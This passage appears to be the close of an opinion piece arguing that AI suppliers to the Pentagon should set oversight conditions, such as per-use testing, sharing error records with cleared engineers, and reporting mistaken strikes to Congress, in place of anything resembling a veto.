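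Suppliers might do better to set conditions that don't look like a veto. They could ask the Pentagon to test a model for each new kind of use, give engineers with security clearances the records of serious errors, and report the number of mistaken strikes to Congress. These terms would leave military decisions to the military and address the errors and hurried checking that officials have blamed for Minab. The Pentagon might reject them too, but its refusal would be harder to explain.
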